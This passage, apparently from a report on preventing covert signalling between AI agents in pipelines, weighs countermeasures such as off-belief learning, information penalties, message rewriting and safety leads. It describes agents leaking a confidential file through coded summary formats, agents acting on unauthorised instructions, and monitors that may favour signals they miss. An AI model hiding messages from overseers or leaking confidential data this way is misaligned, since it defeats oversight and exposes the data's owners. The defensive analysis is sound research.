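After one round, called level 1, agents still inform each other on purpose, but only through facts that the rules guarantee. This restriction can lower the team's score, as a small game shows. Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and the team gains 10 points if Bob names it correctly or loses 10 if he gets it wrong. Alice can switch on a lamp without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet. Agents trained together use the lamp as a code and earn 10, but when paired with agents from other training runs, they lose 10 about half the time. Off-belief agents remove the barrier and reliably earn 5.

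The Hanabi results show the same trade-off. The table gives average scores for two players.

| Training method | With a partner from the same run | With a partner from another run |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 |

Without conventions, agents score about three points lower out of 25. Later levels bring conventions back, so the agents recover those points by level 4. Fukushima and Puphal report that level-1 agents' plays failed only 1.57 percentage points less often than literal information predicts, compared with 21.68 percentage points at level 5.

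The conventions that return are less of a problem for an overseer than ordinary ones. Hu and colleagues prove that a given starting policy leads to only one result, so an overseer could in principle train a copy and use it to read the same signals. In practice, separate runs of the pet game began to diverge at higher levels.

In the four-summary game, the method never produces a code. At level 1, the second subagent treats the form as random and ignores it, so the first has no reason to vary the form by category. At every later level, the second subagent then assumes that the first doesn't signal.

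Applying this to language models is difficult because words also get their meaning by convention. A reader that treated a whole summary as random would learn nothing from it. A designer would first have to separate the summary's literal content from everything else about it, which is easier for a Hanabi hint than for a paragraph.

### Penalizing the information itself

Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, add the amount an action reveals to the training objective:

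E[r] + β·I(A;G|S).

Here r is the reward, A the action, G the agent's private goal and S the situation that an observer can also see. Training encourages the agent to reveal its goal when β is positive and to hide it when β is negative. The method doesn't require a model of the observer. In two simple games, a second agent earned less reward when the first was trained to hide its goal and more when the first was trained to reveal it.

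For a pipeline, G would be the confidential file and S would include the content that the task requires. This penalty counts a bit the same whether or not a monitor can read it, so unlike a penalty for detected signals, it doesn't favor obscure codes. A developer could estimate the quantity by comparing how likely the model is to write a given summary when it has the actual file and when it has other files.

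A finite penalty may still leave a leak. Suppose the four forms are equally good and the team loses 1 point for each bit revealed. The best policy then reveals 0.08 bits and gives the second subagent 40 percent accuracy. A penalty of 10 points per bit lowers this to about 26 percent, but no finite penalty lowers it to chance, 25 percent, because a very slight dependence on the file reveals very little information for the accuracy it adds. If S leaves out something the summary should depend on, the penalty also discourages useful work.

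### What OpenAI said it would change

After the July incident, OpenAI said it was expanding training that rewards models for recognizing a broken or impossible task and then asking for clarification or stopping safely. It is also building environments that teach agents to distrust unauthorized instructions, and others that teach them to stay within their original task and permissions during long jobs. The technical report also lists more safety material earlier in training, wider use of reward models that discourage misaligned behavior, and thresholds for intervening in a training run.

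These changes address the July agents' behavior fairly directly. An agent that stops when a task is impossible has less reason to look for help, and one that distrusts unverified messages is less likely to act on them. But a coded summary comes from an approved agent through the approved channel and contains no instruction to distrust. If the new reward models penalize only the signals they detect, they could also favor signals they miss. OpenAI has only announced plans, and there are no results yet on covert signaling.

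### Giving someone responsibility for the whole

A pipeline can break a rule because no agent is responsible for the result as a whole. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running the same Claude model. In one task, the agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The software had to catch at least 95 percent of cases while staying within a budget that made this impossible.

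With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's software caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agent's. The difference was 3 points on a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, so the gap didn't simply grow with a model's ability.

Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably close the gap between teams and single agents, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. A group chat helped two models somewhat on the sepsis task. The most reliable measure combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, a programmer with authority to fix any part of the system. It brought teams back to the single-agent range on the sepsis task and came close on the news task for every model but one.

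Agents in teams tended to stay within their own assignments. They were less likely to test the finished system or fix the harm they found. On the sepsis task, these differences accounted for 84 percent of the gap. The safety document seems instead to have worked by making agents more cautious in their own part of the work.

The study shows that more communication and review don't necessarily make a team safer, but it isn't evidence about signaling, because none of its teams had a secret to pass on. In the ordering pipeline, a lead responsible for the confidentiality rule could compare files, summaries and orders, which no other agent sees together. The lead would still need the tests from the previous section, because authority alone wouldn't enable it to read a code.

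The table lists what each measure removes and how good the evidence is that it would reduce signaling.

| Measure | What it removes | Main cost | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share the file with the downstream agent | The gap in its knowledge | Impossible if the file must stay confidential | Strong: a theorem |
| Keep the file from the upstream agent | The knowledge to signal | An extra agent and firm isolation | Strong in principle, if isolation holds |
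| Provide a monitored message board | The need to signal what agents may share | Spreads goals as well as facts | Weak: one incident, open to two readings |
| Reward each step on its own | The upstream agent's gain from the final result | A lower score | Moderate: one direct experiment |
| Fix formats or let a program choose | Freedom to vary the output | Less room for judgment | Moderate: sound theory, indirect tests |
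| Add noise | Reliability of each signal | Worse outputs | Weak: calculation only |
| Rewrite messages | Codes in the wording | Lost or altered facts | Good that it reduces signaling, and that it doesn't always end it |
| Change partners or clear histories | Codes learned by one pair | Lost experience | Good for small learned codes, none for shared expectations |
| Other-play | Codes based on interchangeable labels | Little in Hanabi, but needs known symmetries | Strong in games, unknown for language models |
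| Off-belief learning, level 1 | Inferences from a partner's choices | About 3 of 25 points in Hanabi | Strong in games, hard to apply to text |
| Penalize information | Dependence on private facts | May discourage useful work | Weak: two simple games |
| OpenAI's training changes | Reliance on unauthorized messages | Not reported | None yet on signaling |
| Safety lead and safety document | Gaps in responsibility | One agent's time | Good for team safety, none on signaling |
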